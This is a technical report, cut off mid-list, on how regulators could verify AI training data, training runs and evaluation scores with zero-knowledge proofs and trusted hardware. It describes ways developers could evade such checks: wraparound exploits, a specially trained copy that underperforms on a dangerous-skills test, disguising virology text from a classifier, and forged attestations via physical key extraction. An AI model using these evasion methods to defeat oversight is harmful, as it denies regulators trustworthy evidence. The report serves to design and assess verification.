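A very simple model might have a single weight, which it multiplies by the input to predict an output. If the weight is 3 and the training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 10, the model predicts 6, so its error is −4. The gradient is the error times the input, or −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises the weight by 0.8, to 3.8.

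Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies the weights by 10 and stores them as 30 and 38. The step then becomes four equations:

- 10 × prediction = old weight × input (10 × 6 = 30 × 2)
- error = prediction − correct output (−4 = 6 − 10)
- gradient = error × input (−8 = −4 × 2)
- new weight = old weight − gradient (38 = 30 + 8)

The developer commits to all of these numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations. The verifier knows the equations and the commitments, but not the numbers. The next step starts from the same commitment to the new weight, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model.

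### Checking a sum without seeing its terms

Most of the computation in a real training step is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. Many proof systems check such sums with a procedure called sumcheck. Suppose the developer has a hidden table with the entries 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims they add up to 10. The developer writes the table as a formula, f(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b, which gives the four entries when a and b are each 0 or 1.

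1. The developer adds the formula over both values of b and sends the result, 4 + 2a. The verifier sets a to 0 and then to 1, and checks that the two values, 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The expression 4 + 2a now equals 14.
3. The developer sends the formula with a fixed at 5, which is 8 − 2b. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 6, add up to 14.
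4. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, which gives −6. The developer proves that the committed formula also equals −6 at the point (5, 7).

The last step needs a commitment that lets the developer prove the value of a hidden formula at one point without revealing the rest of the formula.

If the developer falsely claimed a total of 11, it would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 4 + 3a, which equals the true one only when a is 0. Real systems pick a from about 2^255 numbers, so the false expression would almost certainly give a wrong value. The developer would then have to keep sending false expressions until the check against the commitment exposed them. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the table, so a table with 8 million entries needs only 23.

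In this simple form, the messages reveal a little about the table, so real systems mask them with random numbers. Many systems also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of the earlier messages. The developer can then produce the proof without interacting with a verifier, and a provider, a regulator and an auditor can each check it later.

Some operations are not sums or products, such as the exponentials softmax uses to turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. For these, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers.

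Whole-number arithmetic also affects the training itself. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with it and lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary arithmetic. They had to round carefully, since always rounding down lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 points in a separate test. A developer would have to plan for the proof before training, because the numbers from an ordinary run contain rounding differences and would not satisfy the equations exactly.

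### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define for claims about language models.

- Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.
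- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data except that the statement is true.

In AI verification, completeness also has an unrelated meaning, the assurance that the declared workloads are all the workloads that ran. A proof about one training run gives the verifier no information about another run that the developer did not declare.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a cheating developer would have about a 1 in 2^127 chance of passing their check. They assume that nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which their commitments rely on. A large quantum computer could solve it and let a developer forge new proofs, but it would not expose the weights behind old commitments, because a properly masked commitment contains no information about them.

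Mistakes in the equations are a more immediate risk. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. If the prime were 101, then 60 + 50 would equal 9. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, warn that a dishonest prover can exploit this wraparound to make a badly trained model look valid. They also found gaps in the soundness of earlier proofs of training and inference. Their system, which is for models made of decision trees, adds checks that every number stays within its permitted range. A regulator would need experts to examine the equations before relying on a proof.

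### Proving the training process

The most direct statement a developer can prove is that it ran a known training algorithm on the committed data. Melissaris and colleagues express it as:

finished model = Train(dataset)

The training algorithm, Train, is public, but the verifier sees only commitments to the model and the dataset. If the proof covers every step from random or public starting weights, it rules out even small undeclared additions to the data, which sampled retraining can miss. An update based on undeclared data would not satisfy the proof's equations.

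In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined this kind of proof and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Preparing the data for the proof took close to an hour, and the final stage took less than 10 minutes.

Training is harder to prove for neural networks because every step includes a backward pass through many layers. *zkDL* (2023) proved an update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it left out softmax, which classifiers and language models need.

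*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive training steps into one. The final proof is just over a megabyte, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second however long the training lasted. Producing the proof is slow, though. For an image model with 10 million weights, proving each step took 22 minutes in an early version, and Liang and colleagues give a later figure of about 15 minutes (882 seconds).

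The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test their training records had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, the proof would take:

18,000 steps × 15 minutes = 270,000 minutes, or about 187 days

This greatly understates the computation needed, since GPT-2 had 12 times as many weights and each step processed about 490,000 tokens rather than 16 images. If both sides accept an auditor who may see the files, retraining takes far less computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its version is about 220 times more efficient per step than Kaizen.

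The developer could reduce the proving time by committing to every checkpoint and proving only the steps that the verifier picks at random. Proving 60 steps at Kaizen's speed would take 15 hours. As with sampled retraining, a handful of false steps would probably go undetected. But if the equations have to hold exactly, attackers can't exploit a tolerance for rounding differences the way they did in Su and colleagues' experiments.

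### Answering questions about a hidden dataset

A proof of training shows that a model came from a committed dataset, but a regulator also wants to know what the dataset contains. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, addresses both in two stages. First, the developer commits to each training example, uses public random numbers to set their order, and proves every training step. Then an auditor proposes a function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the output with a proof that it ran the function on the same committed data and weights.

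For example, the function could calculate the percentage of training passages that are biological sequences, and the developer would not have to show anyone a passage. If the function counts a passage each time training uses it, this is the percentage that the US rule on biological models depended on.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a copyright audit on 1,020 photographs of flowers. They proved that features extracted from each training image differed from those of a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking a billion passages would cost around $100 million, though a simple count would need much less computing per passage than a comparison of images.

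The proof of training was slow, taking between 48 and 328 seconds per image for the largest version of the image model, depending on numerical precision. The system's designers acknowledge that it reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has altered to give the model a hidden flaw. The proof's equations hold whether the training data is poisoned or clean.

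Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, note that a developer who can choose the random seed for training can also bias the model and still prove that it ran the algorithm correctly. They instead prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This works only for models whose training has a well-defined mathematical optimum, such as logistic regression, so it does not work for large neural networks. For those, the verifier can require the developer to use public random numbers.

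### Proofs for fine-tuning

Researchers made proofs practical for larger language models by limiting how much of the model changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a model with less computation. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million, so the proof has to cover far fewer updates.

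*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At 16.8 seconds per step, 18,000 steps would take about three and a half days. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer times on an Nvidia A100. Proving a step on a single training example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds in every case. The *zkLoRA* figures are a safer basis for estimates because Liao and colleagues tested six named models and published their code.

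A small fine-tuning run might use 1,000 examples three times each. With the 3-billion-weight model, at 278 seconds per example including the commitments, one A100 would need nearly 10 days to prove it. A hundred chips could finish in a few hours, because the steps can be proved in parallel once training is over.

Proving how a large model was trained from scratch would take far more computation than the training itself. The 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example learned from 2 trillion tokens, or about a billion passages of 2,000 tokens each. At two minutes per passage, the proofs would take about 33 million chip-hours, compared with about 69,000 for the training. This is probably an underestimate, because the two-minute speed was measured on a smaller model, for a method that updates only the thin matrices.

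Akgül and colleagues' design could also enforce limits on the mix of training data. The developer commits to each example along with details such as its source, and the proof shows that no category exceeded its quota during a pass through the data. A regulator could set the quota for biological sequences at half, although the result would depend on accurate labels. The design lets each update differ from the exact answer by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding and approximations. A cheater might exploit this tolerance, so it would need the same scrutiny as the tolerance in a retraining check.

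A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't show how the original model was trained. A developer could take a model already trained on protein sequences, fine-tune it on English text and produce a valid proof of the fine-tuning. The verifier would have to know about the earlier training already or ask for a separate proof of it.

### Proving a result of the finished model

A result proof skips the training and shows how a committed model performs on a test. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider proving training substantially harder than proving inference, and a test needs only inference. Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, uses this approach:

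1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer turns the declared architecture and the measurement into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test text and sends it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the acceptable range.

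The developer has to commit to the model's weights before seeing the test text, so that it cannot swap or adjust them in response. Otherwise, it could train a special copy of the model to score well on the test, or to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, and then commit to that copy. Choi and colleagues' protocol fixes the dataset first for a similar reason.

But the developer sees the test text, so an auditor would need new text for the developer's next model and could not use this method for questions too sensitive to share.

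Liang and colleagues estimated that a proof for 512 tokens of text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They timed selected operations on synthetic inputs, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added them up. A complete proof for a real model and real text could therefore take longer.

The totals exclude the time needed to commit to the weights. This took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer has to do it only once per model. The measurements also come from a dedicated chip. Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active on the same hardware, so a cloud customer would want a machine to itself.

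The computation needed for the proof grows with the length of the test but does not depend on how long the model trained. The weapons evaluation in the earlier example had 1,000 questions and answers totaling a million tokens. If the time per token stayed the same, proving the 13-billion-weight model's score would take one A100 about 71 hours. An H100 could run the test without a proof in under two minutes. Several chips could divide the work, so a company that trains such models could afford a proof of this size.

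The standard score in zkLLMPoT is the model's loss on the auditor's text. An auditor can also measure how well the model predicts the correct answers to a set of questions, or the difference between its losses on two groups of texts. All these scores are calculated on text that the auditor supplies. Many evaluations of AI agents instead let a model write programs, run them and try again, so an auditor would also need evidence of what happened in the test environment.

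A genuine score also doesn't show that the developer sells the model it committed to. Liang and colleagues prove the score of a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor needs a reliable way to link that copy to the version users receive. Other systems could provide this link for individual requests by proving that an answer came from committed weights. But proving every answer would take a lot of computation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that one such service was demonstrated on a model with 31 billion weights, but its launch announcement gave no proving time.

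### Why a good score does not identify the training data

A result proof verifies the declared architecture and the score but not the training data. Two developers could train on different datasets, reach the same loss, and both produce valid proofs.

The score may still give an auditor a reason to ask questions. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An unusually low loss on protein sequences would likewise suggest that a supposedly general model had learned from many of them. It would not show which database the developer used or whether sequences made up 40 or 60 percent of the data. The auditor could also measure the loss on a single passage as a membership test, but proving the score would not make it better evidence that the model was trained on that passage.

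For some rules, a model's test results may matter more than its training data. If a government worries that a model can design dangerous proteins, a proven score on a suitable test addresses that worry more directly than the share of biological sequences in the model's training data. But a proof of the score alone could not have settled whether the US rule's lower threshold applied to a model.

### Does ZKPROV prove that a model trained on approved data?

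*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) appears to offer proof of a model's training data with far less computation than usual. It is designed for cases such as a hospital that wants assurance that a medical model learned from approved records. The paper describes the system as proving that a model "is trained on a reliable dataset". The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on about 800 biomedical questions, and a laptop produced the proofs in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the number of layers.

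The hospital signs a description of the dataset that includes a fingerprint of its contents. The company that runs the model then fine-tunes it and calculates how much each weight changed. It derives a list of random-looking numbers from secret values tied to the signed description, multiplies each weight change by one of the numbers, and adds up the results for each layer. Namazi and colleagues call each layer's total a binding value. The company proves that the signature is genuine, that the weight changes equal the difference between the new and old models, and that it calculated the binding values correctly.

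None of these equations includes a training step. In the one-weight example, training on the approved data raised the stored weight from 30 to 38, a change of 8. If the random-looking number is 7, the binding value is 8 × 7 = 56. Suppose the company had instead trained on unapproved data and raised the weight to 50. The change would be 20 and the binding value 140. The company could use the same signed description and prove that 20 × 7 = 140, and the verifier would accept the proof.

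The formal security argument has the same gap. In Namazi and colleagues' definition of soundness, a cheating company succeeds only if its proof contains a description that the hospital never signed, so a company that receives a properly signed dataset and then ignores it does not count as cheating. The paper names a separate goal, "dataset exposure binding", under which a valid proof should imply that the dataset influenced the model, but the equations do not establish this.

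ZKPROV therefore proves that a model is bound to an approved dataset, but not that the model trained on it. The binding might be useful as a record of what the company claimed, because the company could not later pair the same commitments with another dataset. Each proof includes a hash of the user's question and the model's response, but no equations for running the model, so it does not show that the response came from the committed weights.

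| What the developer proves | Dataset | Architecture | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training process, as in Kaizen or ZkAudit | The model came from the committed data, and ZkAudit can also prove facts about the contents | The model has the declared architecture | Needs a further proof about the finished model |
| A result, as in zkLLMPoT | Nothing | The committed model has the declared architecture | The model obtained the stated score on the auditor's text |
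| A binding, as in ZKPROV | The developer linked the model to a signed dataset, but may have trained on other data | Nothing | Nothing |

### What the customer still has to reveal

Zero-knowledge proofs protect data and weights better than they protect code. The verifier has to know which equations the proof covers, and the equations for a training step describe the architecture, the loss and how the optimiser updates the weights. Akgül and colleagues, for example, make the learning-rate schedule and the rules for choosing data part of the public statement. A customer that sees its training method as its main advantage over competitors might be as reluctant to publish these details as to show its cloud provider the code.

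Hiding the architecture as well makes an efficient proof harder to build. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) observed in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* that no earlier approach combined a hidden architecture with fast proving and short, quickly checked proofs. A customer could instead disclose the equations only to a regulator bound by confidentiality, who could check the proof and tell the provider whether it was valid.

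## Attesting a training run with trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow because they turn every operation into equations. A developer could instead run ordinary training code on chips that hide it from the machine's operator and sign a report of what they ran. On a server with eight recent Nvidia chips, this protection made training 10 to 13 percent slower. The report can cover the training data, the architecture and the evaluation without revealing the files. But the verifier has to trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machines.

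### How a TEE isolates a workload and signs a report

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor can read everything in memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. AMD sells an equivalent, SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to its AI chips and encrypts the data passing between them and the CPU. The provider can still start, stop and bill for the virtual machine.

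Isolation protects the customer's files, but a verifier also needs to know what is running inside. For this the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report on the code and data in the TEE. With an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip, it works as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the Intel processor hashes its software. The Nvidia chip records its own firmware and settings.
2. A separate Intel program, which runs in an enclave of its own, checks that the hash came from the processor and signs it. The Nvidia chip signs its record with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.
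3. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from each signing key back to Intel or Nvidia, which confirms that genuine hardware signed the report.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values, the published hashes of approved software and firmware.

The customer can encrypt its files before sending them to the provider and release the decryption key only after the report passes these checks. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at startup. Intel and Nvidia each run a service that checks their own reports, and Intel describes a joint service that checks both.

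The certificates lead back to the chip makers, so the verifier has to trust those companies. It also has limited means of inspecting what they built. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to work out how Nvidia's system operates from incomplete public information, because only one component, part of the driver, is open source.

An attestation made at startup identifies the program but not the files it reads afterwards. To check the training data, a verifier needs a program that adds those files to the attestation report.

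### Recording the data and the finished model

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a program for language models. It runs on an Intel processor with TDX and a single Nvidia H100. To attest a training run, it goes through these steps:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine containing the PAL\*M software, and the processor hashes that software.
2. Someone requests a training run and supplies the inputs, or names a dataset the developer already holds. The request includes a challenge, such as a timestamp, so that nobody can present an old report as a new one.
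3. The software reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes the training data, the architecture, the settings and the program that divides text into tokens.
4. It trains the model on the H100 and hashes the finished weights.
5. It puts the type of operation, the challenge and all the hashes into a report, which Intel's signing program signs.
6. A verifier checks the signature, the software's hash and the H100's own attestation, then compares the other hashes with the values it expects.

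Large datasets complicate the third step because they may not fit in protected memory. The test machine had 128 gigabytes of it, while the Pile, a collection of training text, takes up more than 800. Such a dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, which the operator controls. If the software hashed the whole file before training, the operator could swap some passages afterwards, so the software hashes each record as it reads it for training.

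Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the order. The software turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime. Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 101. The product is 105 and the remainder is 4, whatever the order. If the operator replaces the second record with one that becomes 6, the product is 126 and the remainder is 25.

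The software also adds each record's position in the file to the record before hashing it. Otherwise the operator could answer a request for record 12 with record 7 and supply record 12 later. The fingerprint would stay the same, but the operator would have chosen the order of the training data, which can bias a model.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. The developer in the earlier example, who runs English text through a model once and protein sequences three times, would break this condition. The developer could probably meet it by writing three copies of each sequence into the file as separate records. The fingerprint would then also cover the repeats, which matters for a rule about what "primarily" went into training.

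A developer may have committed to its dataset with an ordinary hash before training. The software can link that hash to a multiset hash by attesting that it computed both from the same file. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, so the full collection would take about nine hours at that rate.

The software can also attest other operations, including preparing a dataset, calculating statistics about it, fine-tuning a model, evaluating it and answering users' questions. Each report contains hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can link the reports. If a training report and an evaluation report contain the same hash of the model's weights, the evaluated model is the one trained on the declared data.

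All of this assumes that the training program accurately reports what it does. A program written by the customer could hash one file and train on another, or fetch extra data over the network. So someone the verifier trusts has to read the program and publish its hash as a reference value. The architecture and settings can stay secret, because the program takes them as inputs. A customer with a secret training method would have to show the code for it to the reviewer, but not to the provider.

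Chantasantitam and colleagues confirmed their protocol's guarantees with Tamarin, a tool that searches for ways an attacker could break a protocol. The analysis assumes that the chips work as described and leaves out physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use.

### What the hashing costs

The following times compare runs with and without PAL\*M's hashing and signing. In every case the data stayed on disk.

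| Operation | Model and data | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | GPT-2 (124 million weights), BookCorpus | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, about 52,000 instructions with answers | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Gemma-3-4B, same data | 362 minutes | 370 minutes |
| Evaluation | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 fields) | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
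| Calculating dataset statistics | BookCorpus | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| 50 questions in chat sessions | Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Results for a third model, Phi-4-Mini, were similar. Hashing a record took 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation. This added little to the time for training, which needs a lot of computing per record, but a great deal to the time for counting words. Producing the signed reports took about a second. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, the software could hash it once at the start, and the whole procedure added about three seconds to the GPT-2 run.

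The hashing would remain practical for larger runs. Two trillion tokens, divided into records of 1,024 tokens as in the GPT-2 test, make about 2 billion records. At 2.4 milliseconds each, they would take about 1,300 hours on one processor core. The 64 servers in the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight model have thousands of cores and could split the work, because the partial products can be multiplied together at the end.

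These figures understate the full overhead, because the runs without PAL\*M were already inside a TDX virtual machine. They also come from a single H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues left training across several machines to future work, partly because the verifier would have to handle individual machines that an attacker had taken over.

### Signed records without a TEE

A training platform can produce a similar record without special hardware. In Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues' *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them, which took about 0.4 seconds regardless of training time. The platform uses in-toto, an existing format for signed records of how software was built. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a longer list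 for such records, with the code version, software environment, random seeds and chip type, all tied to the finished model's hash.

The signature shows only that the platform wrote the record, so a verifier has to trust AIBoMGen's operator, who holds the signing key and could sign a false record. The operator can also read the training data, which customers want to prevent. To stop customers from interfering with the record, the platform doesn't let them run their own code and offers only a few kinds of training. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding TEEs later, partly to allow a wider range of code.

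They also acknowledge that "malicious but valid datasets" would evade detection. If someone poisons a dataset but keeps it in the right format, the platform hashes and signs it like any other, and a TEE would do the same.

### From a fingerprint to its meaning

An attested hash establishes which bytes a program used, but a regulator that receives only the hash cannot tell whether the file contains recipes or virology papers. The regulator can check whether the hash matches that of a dataset it already has, but even a tiny change to the file would produce a different hash. To learn about the contents without seeing them, the regulator needs a program that analyzes the dataset inside the TEE and reports the result.

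The two developers in the earlier example each train on 2 trillion tokens. The first developer's dataset is 1 percent virology, and the second's contains none. Suppose a rule requires developers to report any model whose training data is more than 0.5 percent virology.

1. The regulator and the developers agree on a classifier that labels each passage of 1,000 tokens as virology or not. They test it on passages that experts have already labelled. It recognises 95 percent of the virology and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else.
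2. Each developer runs the classifier over its whole dataset inside a TEE. The attestation contains the classifier's hash, the dataset's hash and the share of passages flagged.
3. Each developer trains its model inside a TEE, which attests the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights.
4. The regulator checks that both attestations contain the same dataset hash.

The first dataset has 2 billion passages, of which 20 million are virology. The classifier flags 19 million of these and 9.9 million others, or 1.445 percent of the total. The regulator can correct for the known error rates:

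virology share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

(1.445% − 0.5%) ÷ (95% − 0.5%) = 1%

In the second dataset, the classifier flags 0.5 percent of the passages, and the formula gives zero. Without reading either dataset, the regulator now knows that only the first developer has to report.

The result is sensitive to the error rates. If the second developer's dataset contained many medical articles, the classifier might wrongly flag 1 percent of it instead of 0.5 percent. The formula would then give 0.53 percent virology for a dataset with none, and the developer would appear to have broken the rule. The attestation would still be valid, because the classifier did flag 1 percent of the dataset. A regulator could reduce such errors by having a larger model recheck the flagged passages inside the same TEE.

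A developer might also try to fool the classifier, for example by replacing every letter of its virology papers with the next one in the alphabet and having the training program reverse the change. The classifier should therefore read the text in the form the model receives, or the TEE should attest every step between the classifier and the model. If the regulator kept the classifier's weights secret, developers would find the classifier harder to evade. The TEE could hide the weights from the developer just as it hides the dataset from the regulator. Pilots of confidential evaluations have hidden test questions this way.

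By the earlier estimate, a small classifier could search the whole dataset in about 330 H100 chip-hours. The developer could split the work among separate single-chip machines, so the search would not need a TEE that spans a cluster.

### Who has to be trusted

Regardless of who owns the machines, the verifier must trust the chip makers, the people who reviewed the software, and anyone with physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys and forge attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* and other reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

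Someone who stole a signing key could make a false account of a training run look genuine. This matters more if the people who have access to the machines would gain from lying.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | Who might gain from a false report | Main danger from a physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer rents from an independent provider | The provider | The customer | Theft of the customer's data and weights |
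| A developer owns its data centre | The developer | The developer | Forged reports |
| The developer and the provider are one company | That company | That company | Forged reports about its own models, and theft from its other customers |

A customer that rents from an independent provider has a motive to lie but no physical access to the machines, and the provider's technicians, who do have access, have little reason to help. The customer bears most of the risk from a dishonest technician, who might steal its model. But the customer could buy its own server, extract a key from it and sign a false report that appears to come from genuine hardware. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the report came from a machine in the provider's data centre. Intel (2025) says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines. A provider could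 give the regulator that information without learning anything about the workload.

This arrangement is weaker if the provider has invested in the customer, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, because the provider might be less careful about who enters the building.

A developer that owns its data centre has the motive, the machines and plenty of time to attack a TEE physically. It has no outside operator to hide its files from, so the TEE's only use is to convince the verifier, and a physical attack would undermine that assurance. The verifier would want other safeguards, such as seals, cameras or inspectors on site. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than to make it impossible. Separate meters and recording devices outside the developer's control could provide another check.

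A similar problem arises when one company develops the model and runs the cloud. The provider's assurance about a machine's location is then not independent, so a regulator would need an outside auditor to confirm it. Google also designs many of its own AI chips. For a model trained on those chips, Google could be the prover, the provider and the chip maker, and the chain of certificates would lead back to the company being examined.

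The chip makers do not promise to stop attackers who have physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fixes for the TEE.fail attack because physical attacks were outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise left the company's earlier position unchanged, and Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. However, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different problem that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

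The companies designed these products for customers who worry about a provider's software or its remote administrators, and the limit is reasonable for those customers. But a regulator checking a developer's own data centre has to worry about the owner, and the chip makers did not design the products to resist the owner.

### From one chip to a rack

Until recently, a TEE could protect only a small training run. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for the H100 generation in which each confidential virtual machine has a single AI chip. A later mode, Protected PCIe, covers a server with eight H100s. On the newer B200 and B300, NVIDIA also encrypts the fast links between up to eight chips.

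The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in one rack, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing extends across all of them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform is in production. In April 2026, Ansari had rated attestation by TEEs as still needing research, mainly because the available systems did not support several AI chips at once. These products remove that objection for workloads that fit in one rack.

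Cloud customers can already rent some of this hardware. The security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX virtual machines with H100s on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, and Chantasantitam and colleagues list Microsoft Azure as another provider that supports AI chips with TEEs.

One rack of 72 chips would be enough for a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. Such a run takes about 82,000 H100 chip-hours, or about 47 days on 72 chips at the H100's speed, and the rack's newer chips are faster. The earlier fleet of 60,000 chips would fill more than 800 racks. A TEE might therefore be most useful for the small runs that compute accounting is too coarse to find.

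Attesting a run across many racks is harder than collecting a report from each, because the verifier has to know that every machine in the run was attested and that these machines accepted corrections to the weights only from each other. Otherwise, an unattested machine could join the cluster, calculate corrections from undeclared data and pass them to the others, whose own reports would remain accurate. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a June talk on Nvidia's solution for several machines, and the listing describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of processors and network switches as one trusted system.

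### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s by running each workload twice, with confidential computing on and then off. Training two models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights took 10 to 13 percent longer with it on. The chips did their arithmetic at almost full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the data they exchanged.

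Confidential mode slows model serving less if engineers configure the software well. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 percent, against 30 to 40 percent with some standard configurations. Most of the larger loss came from the main processor sending the chips many small instructions, each of which took at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Grouping the instructions removed most of the delay. Nvidia measured losses of 1 to 7.5 percent in its own inference tests on B300s.

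Even at 13 percent overhead, trusted hardware adds far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. For the 7-billion-weight model, the protection would add about 9,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 33 million for the proofs. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which is heavy in a large run. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for a full Vera Rubin rack in *Confidential AI Solutions*.

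Confidential computing also disables detailed profiling of the programs on the chips, because the profiler could leak protected data. But Asad and Grunseid found that it doesn't raise the chips' energy use, so power meters would still help with compute accounting. The provider would still need its ordinary compute accounting to look for runs that the customer never attested, or for further training after the attested run ended.

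A developer could avoid protecting the whole cluster by using TEEs only to check the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* takes this approach on the grounds that training large models inside a TEE is impractical. Fine-tuning runs on ordinary chips, and a TEE on an ordinary processor later recomputes the parts the client selects, without showing the client the weights. Unlike with Liu and Sharma's recorder, the client doesn't have to trust the software that kept the records. But like other sampled checks, this one would probably miss a few false steps in a long run.

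## Running confidential evaluations in secure enclaves

Secure enclaves can also let an outside evaluator test a developer's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. The developer loads its weights, the evaluator loads its test, and the enclave releases only what both have agreed to release. In August 2026, Google announced that outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models this way. An attestation can show which software ran the test and, if that software hashes the weights, which model it tested. The attestation alone cannot show that customers use the same model or that the questions were good.

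### A pilot with stand-ins for the secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an openly available model, instead of one of its own, and the institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

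OpenMined's software, PySyft, organised the work as follows:

1. Each organisation put its real file on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock files to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on how it could use the real ones.
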